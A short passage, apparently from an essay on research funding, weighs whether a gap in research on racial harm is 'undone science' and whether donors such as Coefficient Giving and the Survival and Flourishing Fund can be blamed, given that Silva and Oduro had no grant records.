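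The gap can therefore reasonably be called undone science, but the case against donors in particular is unproven. Silva and Oduro had no grant records, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had asked Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund for this money. If donors had repeatedly turned down sound proposals because they regarded racial harm as someone else's subject, premise 4 would be true here. If nobody had applied, the next step would be to ask researchers why, and whether the wording of the calls for proposals had put them off.
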